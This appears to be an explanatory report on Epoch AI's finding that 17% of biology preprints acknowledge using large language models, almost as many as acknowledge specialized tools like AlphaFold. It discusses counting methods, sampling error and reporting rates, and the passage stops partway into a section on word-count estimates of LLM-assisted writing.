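# How often biology preprints acknowledge using large language models: Epoch AI's 17% finding

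## Preprints, language models and specialized AI tools in biology

In October 2026, Tara Abrishami reported for the research institute Epoch AI that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The report, *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, found that only slightly more preprints acknowledge using specialized AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

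An acknowledgment here is any statement in a paper that its authors used an AI system. It may appear in the methods section, in a separate disclosure statement, or among the thanks to colleagues and funders at the end.

### Preprints and bioRxiv

A preprint is a research paper that its authors post publicly before, or without, peer review, in which a journal asks other specialists to criticize a manuscript. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York founded bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, in 2013. The nonprofit openRxiv now runs it and medRxiv, a sister server for medicine. According to openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026), staff screen submissions before posting them and make every decision, with advice from affiliated scientists and help from automated tools. They can reject fabricated or dangerous work, and they require authors to be real people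 affiliated with an institution. Authors may use AI if they take responsibility for the result. This screening does not establish whether a paper's conclusions are right.

Preprint screening usually takes days, while peer review, revision and production at a journal often take many months, so a journal article published today may have been written last year. This delay matters a great deal when habits change quickly, as they did in mathematics in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page gives the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use as 4% in April and 25% in August. A count of journal articles from that August would have missed most of the rise, because their authors had finished the manuscripts before it happened.

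*Nature* expects the most popular preprint servers to take in more than 900,000 preprints in 2026, a quarter more than in 2025 and about twice as many as in 2022, according to a summary in 72news.ru's *Число научных препринтов выросло на четверть за год* (2026). (The total includes papers that authors posted on more than one server.) According to the same summary, the neuroscientist Ruslan Rust and colleagues compared about 73,000 biomedical preprints with their peer-reviewed versions and found that the main conclusions had changed substantially in only 10% of cases. This is some evidence that preprints resemble their published versions, though Rust's group compared only abstracts, and only for preprints that a journal later accepted.

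Posting preprints is voluntary, and the custom varies widely between fields. In a survey from 2021–2022, about 65% of physicists and astronomers planned to post most of their future papers as preprints, against fewer than 10% of medical researchers. Biologists who post on bioRxiv may therefore differ from those who don't. A count of acknowledgments in preprints also misses authors who post a preprint first and disclose AI use only when a journal asks for it. Some journals now require this disclosure. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* (JCI) and its sister journal *JCI Insight* require an explicit AI disclosure in every manuscript they publish.

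### What an LLM does and what AlphaFold does

An LLM is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further so that its continuations are useful answers. Given a question or an instruction, it computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Since summaries, translations, emails and computer programs are all text, the same model can produce any of them, and a biologist needs no special training to ask. The output can be fluent but wrong, and one of the warning signs that openRxiv's screeners look for is a large number of references to papers that do not exist.

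LLMs can also act as agents, carrying out a series of steps on a computer with little supervision. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from NTI, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, describes how researchers give general directions to products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agent writes and runs the analysis code, fixes errors, and can operate specialized biology software.

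AlphaFold is built for one task, predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are twenty standard kinds, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it can do. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but measuring a single structure can take months of work with X-rays or electron microscopes. Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in 2021, and Innovation Growth Lab (2025) describes it as addressing a longstanding problem in structural biology.

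The user enters the sequence as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. The software then finds related sequences from other organisms, because positions in the chain that tend to change together over evolution are often in contact in the folded protein. The network uses all of these sequences to compute a position for each atom, and it gives every amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Users can generally rely on parts of the structure that score above 90. Scores below 50 often mark floppy stretches with no fixed shape, whose predicted shape means little. The network also estimates how well it has placed different parts of the protein relative to one another, whereas chatbot answers normally come with no comparable measures of confidence.

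Many biologists never run AlphaFold themselves because a public database already holds about 200 million of its predictions. The predictions also haven't replaced laboratory work. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that researchers still determine structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before. They seem to use the predicted structures to help determine the experimental ones. So a paper that mentions AlphaFold may still be based mostly on experiments, just as ChatGPT may have contributed very little to a paper that mentions it.

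AlphaFold is the best known of many AI models for biology. Epoch AI's catalog of those released since September 2024 lists 1,196, and nearly half are for engineering proteins or designing small molecules, such as a drug that binds tightly to a given protein. ESM-2 was trained on millions of protein sequences, and biologists adapt it to predict a protein's function or the effect of a mutation. Researchers can use Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, to judge whether a change in a genome is likely to be harmful.

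In a comparison of general-purpose and specialized AI, ESM-2 belongs with AlphaFold among the specialized tools, even though it is technically a language model. Epoch AI's catalog describes models of its type as language models trained on biological sequences. ESM-2 works with sequences of amino acids, so it cannot summarize an article or correct a paragraph.

Scientists use LLMs and specialized AI models together. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, drew on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized models and a survey of over 600 scientists. Most of the team work at Google or Google DeepMind, which make both kinds of tool. They concluded that the two complement each other, with scientists using LLMs for general analysis, coding and manuscripts, and specialized models for predictions within a field and for generating or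 classifying data.

### Where AI could enter a single paper

A hypothetical laboratory is studying a soil bacterium that can break down an antibiotic. The researchers have identified the enzyme responsible, but nobody has measured its structure. They want to know which part of the enzyme binds the drug, so they plan to alter a few amino acids and see whether the bacterium still survives treatment. They could use AI at almost any stage of this work.

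| Step | What AI might do | Where the paper might mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | An LLM summarizes forty earlier papers on similar enzymes | Probably nowhere; perhaps a disclosure statement |
| Structure prediction | AlphaFold predicts the enzyme's shape from its sequence | Methods, a figure caption, the reference list |
| Choosing mutations | ESM-2 scores which changes are likely to disable the enzyme | Methods, the reference list |
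| Analysis code | An LLM writes the script that fits curves to the growth data | Methods, or only a comment in the shared code |
| Drafting | An LLM turns the group's notes into an introduction | Disclosure statement or thanks |
| Editing | An LLM corrects the English of the finished text | Disclosure statement or thanks |

The JCI's editors assume that many, perhaps most, of their authors already use AI for tasks such as literature searches, data analysis, writing and translation.

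The group would find it hard to leave AlphaFold out of the paper, because one of the figures shows a predicted structure and readers need to know that it is a prediction and which parts of it to trust. The paper could omit everything the LLM did without readers noticing. If the group does mention the LLM, a single sentence is enough to count the paper among those that acknowledge LLM use, whether the LLM corrected punctuation or wrote the code behind every result. And if the group asked an agent to run AlphaFold, they might well name AlphaFold in the methods and forget to mention the agent.

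### Use, traces and acknowledgment

The question of whether the imaginary paper's authors "used AI" has three different answers, depending on what an observer can see.

Investigators measure scientists' actual use of AI by surveying them or examining the records of an AI product. In a survey by Codreanu and colleagues, nearly half of the scientists reported using some form of AI every day. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. Such records show in detail what people ask for, but they can't show what fraction of all scientists use an LLM, since everyone in the sample had signed up for one.

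*Traces of use* are the marks an LLM leaves in a paper's wording. Researchers estimate them from words that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT appeared. Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, applied such a method to the full texts of open-access biomedical papers and found excess LLM-associated vocabulary in 89% of them by the end of 2025.

The 17% figure for biology measures *acknowledged use*, meaning use that authors state in their papers. To find such statements for its series on mathematics, Epoch AI has AI models analyze the full text of preprints that mention AI, according to its *AI adoption and use* page.

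Acknowledged LLM use and traces of LLM use in the prose overlap only partly. Suppose the antibiotic group used an LLM only to write its analysis script, and said so in the methods. The paper would then contain an acknowledgment but no trace in the prose. If the LLM drafted the introduction and nobody mentioned it, there would be a trace but no acknowledgment. If it only summarized the forty earlier papers, there might be neither, although it could have shaped the whole project. Traces can also appear without use, because people pick up words from what they read. This is one reason why vocabulary is better evidence about thousands of papers than about any one of them.

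Kobak's 89% and Abrishami's 17% measure different quantities in different collections of papers. They therefore do not contradict each other, and subtracting one from the other does not give the share of biologists who use an LLM without disclosing it.

### Epoch AI and its data insights

Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that collects data on the development and use of AI. According to its *Making sense of AI* page, it began in 2021 as a group of volunteers compiling information on machine learning models, and became an organization after their 2022 paper on trends in training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. Much of its work still concerns chips, data centers and the abilities of new models, but it has more recently added polls and studies of how people use AI.

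Epoch AI's data insights are short investigations, each built around one graph and one main conclusion. Epoch AI (2026) reported publishing 38 new ones in 2025 and presented them as citable sources for readers with little time. The format suits a number that people will quote, but it leaves less room than a research paper would to explain how the number could mislead.

The report also lists paying clients, including OpenAI, which commissioned part of a mathematics benchmark, and Google DeepMind, which commissioned a study of where AI might stand in 2030. Both companies have products in the biology comparison between language models and specialized tools, since OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Google DeepMind makes AlphaFold. It is not obvious which result either company would prefer, and Epoch AI discloses its funders, clients and conflicts of interest.

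The biology finding is part of a wider effort by Epoch AI, which keeps running estimates of the share of papers in biology, physics, statistics and mathematics that acknowledge LLM use. It last updated these estimates on November 9, 2026.

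## What Epoch AI counted and what it found

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* has a short summary of Abrishami's finding, dated October 30, 2026. It gives the 17% share for LLMs but not the percentage for specialized tools, the sample size or the months the preprints are from. The worked examples below therefore assume 1,000 preprints, of which 170 acknowledge LLMs and 180 acknowledge specialized tools. The 1,000 and the 180 are made up for illustration.

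Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, that biologists now acknowledge LLMs almost as much as tools like AlphaFold, and that LLMs are widely used for literature review, writing, coding and other tasks. But the result is a share of papers, which can differ from the share of biologists who use LLMs. A paper with twelve authors counts once, even if only one of them used an LLM, and a laboratory that posts ten preprints in a year counts ten times as much as one that posts a single preprint.

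### Finding the acknowledgments

If a biology count used the same method as Epoch AI's mathematics series, in which AI models read only the preprints that a word search flags as mentioning AI, some names would produce false matches. "Claude" appears in the address line of many French biology papers because of Université Claude Bernard Lyon 1. GEMINI is also a program for exploring genetic variants, about ten years older than Google's model, and "perplexity" is both the name of an AI search company and a setting in a popular method for plotting data from single cells. An AI model could discard these matches fairly easily by reading the surrounding sentence, but it would never see a paper that the word search missed, such as one whose authors thank only "a writing assistant".

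In *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, describes doing a similar job by hand. De Bie opened all 152 new papers from one working week, September 14–18, 2026, in two fields on arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics and physics. De Bie recorded what each paper stated about AI, then emailed the authors, asking them to add a statement if there was none. Some authors refuse to name the exact model they use, so a search for product names alone would miss them. The statements were usually at the end of the introduction or in a separate section, so a search of only the acknowledgments would also have missed many of them.

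Once a paper has passed the word search, the AI model still has to judge it correctly. Suppose that 150 of the 1,000 biology preprints contain an acknowledgment, and that the model recognizes 95% of these but also wrongly accepts 3% of the other 850. It will report about 143 correct cases and 25 false ones, so the published share will be 17% when the true share is 15%. False alarms outnumber misses in this example, despite their lower rate, because far more papers lack an acknowledgment than contain one. Reading more papers wouldn't help, because the same error rates would apply to them.

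The remedy is for people to check a random sample of the language model's decisions, including papers it rejected. Epoch AI checked its catalog of biology models differently. It used language models to filter the candidate papers and extract the details, then gave the most important biology models extra manual review. This suits a catalog, where a mistake about an obscure model does little harm. But every paper counts equally in a percentage, so checking the important ones would reveal little about the error in the total.

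### Hard cases

Even a reader who made no mistakes would need rules for what to count. The plain meaning of "acknowledges LLM use" covers any paper whose authors say they used an LLM in the research or the writing. Several common kinds of biology paper are hard to classify under this definition, and Abrishami's rules may classify some of them differently from this report.

If a team gives ChatGPT a genetics exam and publishes its marks, the methods section may describe hundreds of LLM runs at length, but the LLM is what the team is testing. If the count is meant to measure how many biologists have adopted LLMs as tools, the paper should not count unless the team also used an LLM for something else, such as its analysis code. It is harder to decide about a team that builds an LLM-based program for labeling cell types and tries it out on published data, because the LLM is both the subject of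 the paper and a working tool. I see no obviously right rule for that case.

Biologists call ESM-2 a protein language model, and a classifier that goes by the phrase will put this specialized tool in the wrong column. An error of this kind affects the comparison twice, since it adds a paper to the LLM total and takes one away from the specialized total. With 170 and 180 papers, five such errors are enough to produce a tie at 175. (If the authors also used AlphaFold, the paper stays in the specialized column and the error only counts once.)

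It is also unclear which programs belong in the specialized column. Cellpose, which outlines cells in microscope images, is a neural network, and so is the software that converts a nanopore sequencer's electrical signal into DNA letters, but many biologists think of both as ordinary laboratory software. Counting all such programs would give a higher specialized share than counting only well-known models like AlphaFold, and the LLM share might then no longer be close to it.

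Coding assistants are simpler to classify. GitHub Copilot and Claude Code run on LLMs, so a statement that the authors wrote their scripts with either one counts as an acknowledgment of LLM use, even without the words "language model". But a count of papers won't include the acknowledgment if it appears only in a comment in the authors' shared code.

When a paper mentions a grammar checker, its text may not show whether the authors used an LLM. Grammarly is much older than ChatGPT but now includes LLM features, and readers can't tell from an acknowledgment which features the authors used. De Bie makes a similar complaint about the word "proofreading", which in mathematics can mean checking the language or checking the proofs.

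A statement that the authors used no AI should clearly not count, though it contains all the words that a search looks for. De Bie's data show how much this and the treatment of language editing can matter:

| What the 152 mathematics papers stated | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 85 | 55.9% |
| No use of AI | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
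| AI for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

In the plain sense of the word, 61 papers (40%) acknowledge using a language model. The share would be 44% if a careless search also counted the six papers that deny using one, and 35% if the rules excluded help with language and presentation. The proportions may differ in biology, but anyone counting biology preprints has to make the same decisions about what to include.

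The count can also depend on which version of a paper is checked. De Bie received 33 replies, and several authors promised to add an AI statement when they first revised their paper. Those papers would then change from a "no" to a "yes", even though their authors had used AI no differently. Biologists can post revised versions on bioRxiv too, so counts of first and latest versions may differ.

A paper that acknowledges both an LLM and AlphaFold belongs in both columns, so the two shares can't be added to find how many preprints acknowledge any AI. In the illustration, the total could be from 18%, if every paper that acknowledges an LLM also acknowledges a specialized tool, to 35%, if no paper acknowledges both.

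### Sampling error

If Epoch AI counted a random sample of preprints, the share in the sample will differ somewhat from the share among all of them. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of papers. For a share of 17% and 1,000 papers, it is √(0.17 × 0.83/1,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, about 2.3 points, so the interval runs from 14.7% to 19.3%. If someone drew many such samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

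The margin shrinks slowly as the sample grows, because halving it takes four times as many papers. It is about 4.7 points with 250 papers and 1.2 points with 4,000. If the sample includes a large share of the preprints from the period, the margin is smaller than the formula gives. With 1,000 papers out of 4,000, for example, it falls from 2.3 points to 2.0. A count of every preprint from the period would have no sampling error for that period, but it could still contain all the classification errors described above.

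The formula also assumes that the papers are independent. Laboratories often reuse disclosure statements from one manuscript to the next, so ten preprints from one group carry less information than ten from different groups. If the sample contains many papers from the same groups, the true margin of error is wider than the formula gives.

### Comparing two shares of the same papers

Both shares come from the same papers, so the gap between them depends only on the papers that acknowledge one kind of tool and not the other. The two intervals overlap when each share has a margin of 2.3 points, but this is the wrong test of whether the shares differ.

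If b papers acknowledge only an LLM and c papers acknowledge only a specialized tool, the gap is (c − b)/n, and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. The size of the error therefore depends on how far the two groups of papers overlap, which the two shares alone don't reveal. In the illustration with 170 and 180 papers, the gap is always one percentage point, but its margin varies:

| Papers acknowledging both | LLM only | Specialized tool only | Gap and 95% margin, in points |
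|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 180 | 1.0 ± 3.7 |
| 31 | 139 | 149 | 1.0 ± 3.3 |
| 120 | 50 | 60 | 1.0 ± 2.1 |

If acknowledging an LLM were unrelated to acknowledging a specialized tool, about 31 papers would acknowledge both by chance. The ordinary formula for two separate samples is correct only in this case. The overlap could plausibly be larger, because laboratories that do a lot of computing may be more likely to use both, and authors who list their software carefully may be more likely to acknowledge both.

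All three margins are too wide to show which kind of tool is ahead. For a one-point gap to exceed its margin of error, the count would need about 4,200 papers if the overlap were as large as in the last row, and about 11,000 if it were no larger than chance. But even with 1,000 papers and no overlap, the data would be hard to reconcile with a lead of more than about five points for the specialized tools. A modest sample can therefore support the description "almost as often". The description applies only to acknowledgments, since biologists may be much more willing to mention AlphaFold than ChatGPT.

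### The mathematics count

Epoch AI published a similar finding about mathematics six weeks earlier, on September 18, 2026, according to its *AI in math*. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) reports that the share on arXiv rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. If the 6% is a share of all the August preprints, as the wording suggests, about a quarter of the papers that acknowledged AI gave it this much credit.

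Sampling error can't explain the 21-point rise from April to August. The two months cover different papers, so the formula for two separate samples applies here. It gives a margin of error of about 3 points if each month had 1,000 papers, and about 9 points if each had only 100. Part of the rise could still come from authors becoming more willing to disclose AI use, as the replies to De Bie's emails suggest can happen.

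De Bie counted by hand a few weeks later and found a much higher share, 40%, with a margin of about 8 points. Part of the difference may be real growth. If the share had kept rising by 5 points a month, it would have been around 30% by the middle of September. The rest could come from the choice of fields, since De Bie read only classical analysis and representation theory, or from differences in how a person and an AI model read.

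The two counts differ even more on what AI contributed. De Bie found that 35% of papers reported using AI for the mathematics, while 6% of papers in Epoch AI's August count credited it with a substantial contribution. These figures are compatible, because asking an LLM to check a proof is a mathematical use, but few authors would call it a substantial contribution. The 17% figure for biology includes acknowledged LLM use whether or not the contribution was substantial.

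It is unclear from Epoch AI's summaries whether the biology and mathematics counts followed the same rules. The mathematics finding is about "AI use", while the biology finding is about "LLM use". This difference matters much more in biology, where "AI use" would include AlphaFold. The mathematics figures are also for particular months, but the biology summary gives no month for the 17%. The period makes a large difference when a share is changing quickly. If the mathematics share had risen in a straight line from April to August, the pooled figure for those months would have been about 14%, far above April's level and far below August's.

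The figures of 17% and 25% therefore don't establish that mathematicians have taken up LLMs faster than biologists. The gap of 8 points is smaller than the gap between Epoch AI's and De Bie's counts within mathematics. Biology papers also often have many more authors than the 152 mathematics papers De Bie counted, which had around 300 authors, or two each. If every author had a 10% chance of using an LLM on a given paper, independently of the others, and every paper disclosed it, 19% of papers with two authors would acknowledge an LLM, compared with 52% of papers with seven.

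## What the comparison with AlphaFold shows

Nearly as many biology preprints acknowledge LLMs as acknowledge specialized AI tools. To infer from this that biologists use the two about equally, we have to assume that tools with more users appear in more papers and that authors report LLMs as readily as they report specialized tools.

Acknowledgments can support a comparison between LLMs and specialized tools even if they miss most use of both. If authors reported a third of their LLM use and a third of their specialized tool use, equal shares of preprints acknowledging each would still mean equal use. The comparison fails if authors are much more likely to report one kind of AI than the other, and there are good reasons to think they are.

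### Use and reporting rates

The acknowledged share is the product of two quantities, neither of which Epoch AI's count measures separately:

acknowledged share = share of papers using the AI × reporting rate

The reporting rate is the fraction of papers using a given kind of AI that acknowledge using it. The relation is exact as long as nobody acknowledges AI they did not use.

Suppose that the authors of 60% of preprints used an LLM and 28% of them said so. The acknowledged share would be 16.8%. If the authors of only 20% of preprints used a specialized tool but 90% of them said so, the acknowledged share would be 18%. The two shares would then be almost equal, although three times as many papers used an LLM. Very different invented figures give the same result:

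| Relative use | LLM use × reporting rate | Specialized use × reporting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as many papers use LLMs | 60% × 28% = 16.8% | 20% × 90% = 18% |
| The same number of papers use each | 30% × 56% = 16.8% | 30% × 60% = 18% |
| More than twice as many use specialized tools | 20% × 84% = 16.8% | 45% × 40% = 18% |

If the counts are accurate, at least 17% of the preprints used an LLM and at least 18% used specialized tools. Either share could be as high as 100%, because some use may go unacknowledged. The number of papers using LLMs could therefore be anywhere from about a sixth of the number using specialized tools to more than five times that number.

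Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Abrishami found a rise in mathematics from 4% in April to 25% in August. That could occur if use and reporting both rose from 20% to 50%, since 20% of 20% is 4% and 50% of 50% is 25%. Use would then have grown two and a half times rather than sixfold.

The share of preprints that acknowledge using an LLM can rise even if no more papers use one and authors are no more likely to report any particular task. Suppose that out of 1,000 preprints, 200 used an LLM for analysis and 400 used one only for wording, and that authors report 54% of the analysis cases and 15% of the wording cases. That gives 108 + 60 = 168 acknowledgments, which is 16.8% of all preprints and 28% of the 600 that used an LLM, the reporting rate in the first row of the table. If 100 of the wording-only groups also start using an LLM for analysis, the total rises to 162 + 45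 = 207, or nearly 21% of all preprints.

### Why authors report AlphaFold more readily

The hypothetical study of the antibiotic-degrading enzyme could hardly omit AlphaFold, because the predicted structure is part of its evidence and a reviewer would ask where the structure came from. Biologists also customarily cite the paper that introduced such a program, and the license on AlphaFold's public database requires users to give credit.

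The methods section has to explain what the LLM-written analysis script did, such as which curve it fitted to the growth data, but another laboratory could repeat the analysis from that description without knowing that an LLM wrote the code. An LLM's corrections to the English are even easier to leave unmentioned, because no result depends on them.

Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) use a similar standard in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* to explain why surveys find much more AI use than publications do. Under this standard, a paper should include whatever readers need to interpret and replicate its results, and they suggest that most of scientists' LLM use doesn't need to be reported.

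The LLM uses that authors can most easily leave unmentioned also seem to be the most common. Reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's research messages in the ChatGPT records that Liao and colleagues analyzed. In biomedical papers, Kobak estimates that authors used LLMs for 68% of paragraphs in Discussion sections and 32% of paragraphs in Methods sections. Both findings cover broader groups than biologists who post preprints, but these biologists are unlikely to be very different.

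How a team used AI probably matters more for reporting than which kind of AI it used. If a team has an LLM extract the body sizes of 5,000 species from old field reports, the LLM's output is the team's data, and the methods section has to describe how the team got it. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It classes text analysis with an LLM and image classification with neural networks as highly engaged use, and using a chatbot for spellchecking, literature search and coding as instrumental use with low engagement. LLMs are much more likely than AlphaFold to be used for instrumental work.

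Disclosure rules can narrow the gap in reporting. The policy that Jackson and colleagues describe requires authors to state which AI tools they used and for which tasks, with no exception for tasks that don't affect the results. But such rules also change what an acknowledgment means. Trišović and colleagues treat a model's presence in a paper as a strong sign that it was important to the work. This is reasonable for a structure prediction in the methods section, but much less so for a sentence that a journal requires from anyone who used ChatGPT to fix their grammar.

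### Specialized tools that authors leave out

Authors do not report every use of specialized tools either. A biologist might run AlphaFold on thirty proteins, choose one for laboratory work because its predicted shape looks promising, and write only about the experiments. Another might look up a structure in AlphaFold's public database, form an idea about how the protein works, and test it by a method that doesn't depend on the structure. In both cases AlphaFold shaped the research, but the authors could leave it out without breaking any convention.

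Other specialized models run inside larger programs, and the user may not know they are there. Developers also adapt existing models into new ones, which make up 253 (about one in five) of the 1,196 biology models in Epoch AI's catalog. ESM-2 is the base for 58 of these, compared with 15 for ProtBERT, another protein language model, and 7 for AlphaFold 2. A biologist who uses one of the 58 may name only the adapted version, in which case a search for "ESM-2" would miss the paper. Searching for every adapted version would require a very long list of names.

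A count can also be too high because it includes papers that mention a specialized tool without using it. Many biology papers cite AlphaFold in the introduction as an example of recent progress. Trišović and colleagues measured this kind of overcount by classifying the sentences around each citation of an AI model. Over five years, counting citations would have overstated adoption by 160%, with 260 papers citing a model for every 100 that used one. Having an LLM classify the citations reduced the overstatement to 22% without further correction. An AI model reading whole preprints for Epoch AI should have little trouble with the obvious cases. Still, it is more likely to mistake a background mention for use with AlphaFold than with ChatGPT, because few biology papers have reason to discuss ChatGPT unless they used or studied it.

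### How common specialized AI is in biology papers

Earlier studies found much lower shares of papers using AI than Epoch AI did. Trišović and colleagues built on Epoch AI's list of foundation models, which are large pretrained models that users can adapt to many tasks. They traced about 522,000 papers citing 1,629 such models released by 2024, and estimate that 1.5% of all scientific publications in 2024 used or customized one. Linguistics had the highest share, at 38%, followed by computer science at 19% and engineering at 4.3%, so biology's share must have been below 4.3%. Most of the foundation models that biologists used were specific to biology.

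It is not obvious how to reconcile this with the specialized share of more than 17% among biology preprints in Epoch AI's 2026 report. Growth could explain some of the difference. The use of foundation models in biology grew by 107% a year over the three years to 2023, and two more years of doubling would take a share of 4.3% to about 17%. But 4.3% is an upper limit, and biology's actual share may have been well below it. The two counts also differ in what they cover, because Trišović's group could detect only models that a paper formally cites, and their list left out specialized programs that are not foundation models. Biologists who post preprints may also adopt new tools sooner than biologists in general.

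Definitions alone can make estimates of AI use differ greatly. Trišović and colleagues note that previous estimates of AI adoption across science range from 0.75% by 2025 to 5.3% as early as 2021. Some of these studies count any paper that uses AI terms, even if it only discusses AI. Castro-Torres and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in a study of 227 million scholarly works from 1960 to 2024. They had an LLM copy out the sentences in each abstract that describe methods, list those methods, and label each one as AI or not. As a check, three people independently coded each of 911 abstracts. The study found roughly exponential growth in AI methods after 2015 across the sciences, though mostly within a few topics closely tied to computer science.

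Searching abstracts can miss papers that used AI. The antibiotic study would probably report in its abstract which amino acids bind the drug, but mention AlphaFold only in its methods section. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which covers biology and five other natural sciences, also identifies AI papers from titles and abstracts, so it could miss a study like this one. Such searches may not miss many studies, though, since Castro-Torres and colleagues got consistent results when they applied a similar method to the full text of several hundred thousand articles in the journal *PLOS One*.

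An analysis by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, gives more detail on subfields. It covers more than 29,000 publications since 2010 that combine AI with one of ten areas of biology, including neuroscience, cancer research and protein structure prediction. The tasks their titles and abstracts mention most often are classification, diagnosis and segmentation, which means outlining objects such as cells in an image. Convolutional neural networks, a type of model common in image analysis, were rare before 2015 but have been the most frequently mentioned method since. Areas that depend on microscope images or medical scans, such as cell biology, have many papers on computer vision. Protein structure prediction involves a lot of AI but little computer vision.

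CSET's analysis excludes papers that don't use AI, so it can't show AI's share of any subfield. But it suggests that AlphaFold isn't typical of specialized AI in biology, much of which is used to sort and measure images. Epoch AI's catalog has nine categories, including protein design models, vaccine design models and research agents, but none for image analysis. If Abrishami's count of preprints took its list of specialized tools from the catalog, it would have left out many programs that cell biologists use.

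Differences between subfields limit how widely biologists can use any one specialized tool. An ecologist counting seabirds has no use for a protein structure, but any biologist could use an LLM to write up results. So although similar shares of all preprints acknowledge LLMs and specialized tools, the shares may differ within a particular subfield. Imagine that 300 of 1,000 preprints have data that suit specialized tools, and that 165 of them (55%) acknowledge one, compared with 15 of the other 700 (2%). That makes 180 in total, or 18%. If 17% of the preprints in each group acknowledge an LLM, those in the first group acknowledge specialized tools far more often than LLMs, and those in the second group do so far less often.

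### LLM agents that run specialized tools

Biologists can now use specialized tools through an LLM, although the comparison treats the two as alternatives. In April 2026, OpenAI announced plugins that connect its agent Codex to AlphaFold and to several biological databases, including PubMed, which indexes biomedical papers, and UniProt, which catalogs proteins. Buntz (2026) describes trying them in *As OpenAI releases GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Codex took about 11 minutes to build a web page where a user enters a protein's UniProt identifier and sees its AlphaFold structure as a rotatable model, colored by confidence. The agent first queried AlphaFold's database about three proteins to learn the format of the results, then wrote the page and checked screenshots to confirm that the structure appeared. A second page, which plots the results of any PubMed search by year and type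 of evidence, took about 7 minutes.

In this test, Codex wrote software that retrieves existing AlphaFold predictions; it did not run AlphaFold to make new ones. The finished page gets the predictions directly from AlphaFold's database, so later visitors don't need an LLM. A biologist who copied a structure from the page into a preprint would be relying on both AlphaFold and LLM-written code, but would probably credit only AlphaFold.

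Agents can also run specialized models, and Google DeepMind gives tools for designing proteins and materials as examples. If biologists adopt such agents, many papers that use a specialized tool will also use an LLM. The acknowledged shares might not show this, because authors may mention only one of the two. For example, a preprint would count only toward the LLM share if its authors wrote just that they "analyzed the protein with Codex," and only toward the specialized share if they described the prediction but left out the agent. Epoch AI's catalog handles this by giving each agent its own entry, with links to the models it runs. A count of preprints could similarly record the agent and the specialized tool separately, but only if authors name both.

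Some new products are hard to classify as either LLMs or specialized tools. One is GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences research model that OpenAI released to a limited group of customers at the same time as the plugins. OpenAI intends it for synthesizing evidence, generating hypotheses and planning experiments. It handles many tasks in ordinary language, as LLMs do, but OpenAI built it for biology, so it could be classified as either. Epoch AI's catalog puts both leading LLMs and the DNA model Evo 2 in a "general-purpose" category. That is sensible for a catalog of models, but the category can't be used to compare LLMs with specialized tools because it includes both.

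### What the two shares imply about use

The comparison gives some evidence that biologists use LLMs more than specialized tools, provided that authors report specialized tools more readily, although it can't establish that they use the two equally. With acknowledged shares of 17% for LLMs and 18% for specialized tools, more papers used LLMs if the reporting rate for LLMs is less than about 94% of the rate for specialized tools. That requires a much smaller difference than the 28% and 90% in the invented example. If the count wrongly includes background mentions of AlphaFold, the evidence for higher LLM use is stronger, because those mentions make the use of specialized tools look more common than it is.

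Codreanu and colleagues surveyed scientists directly, so their results don't depend on what papers report. Their respondents use specialized models about as much as they use coding assistants. Coding assistants are only one way of using LLMs, so overall LLM use is probably more common than use of specialized models. However, the survey covers all the sciences, and biology may have more specialized models than most fields.

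Specialized tools could still be more common than LLMs if enough of their use goes unreported. If 60% of preprints used an LLM, specialized tools would match them only if authors reported about 30% of their specialized use. Authors probably wouldn't leave out 70% of the AlphaFold predictions that support their results, but omitting that much is much more plausible for the neural networks inside ordinary laboratory software. The comparison therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that more biology preprints used an LLM than used AlphaFold or another specialized model that biologists choose and run by name.

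## Estimating LLM use from the text of papers

Researchers also estimate LLM use from the wording of papers, which doesn't depend on authors disclosing it. Some count words across a large collection of papers and estimate what share were written with an LLM's help. Others run AI-text detectors, which classify individual passages as written by an LLM or by a person.

The 89% figure for biomedical papers comes from an August 2026 study by Lena Holzwarth, Rita González-Márquez and Kobak, which used word counts to estimate LLM-assisted writing, meaning text that an LLM drafted, translated or edited to any degree.

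### From word counts to a share of papers

In earlier work, Kobak's team found 379 words that became much more common in biomedical abstracts in 2024. These marker words, as researchers call them, could all appear in a paper on any topic. They include "delves", but also many ordinary words, such as "potential" and "these".

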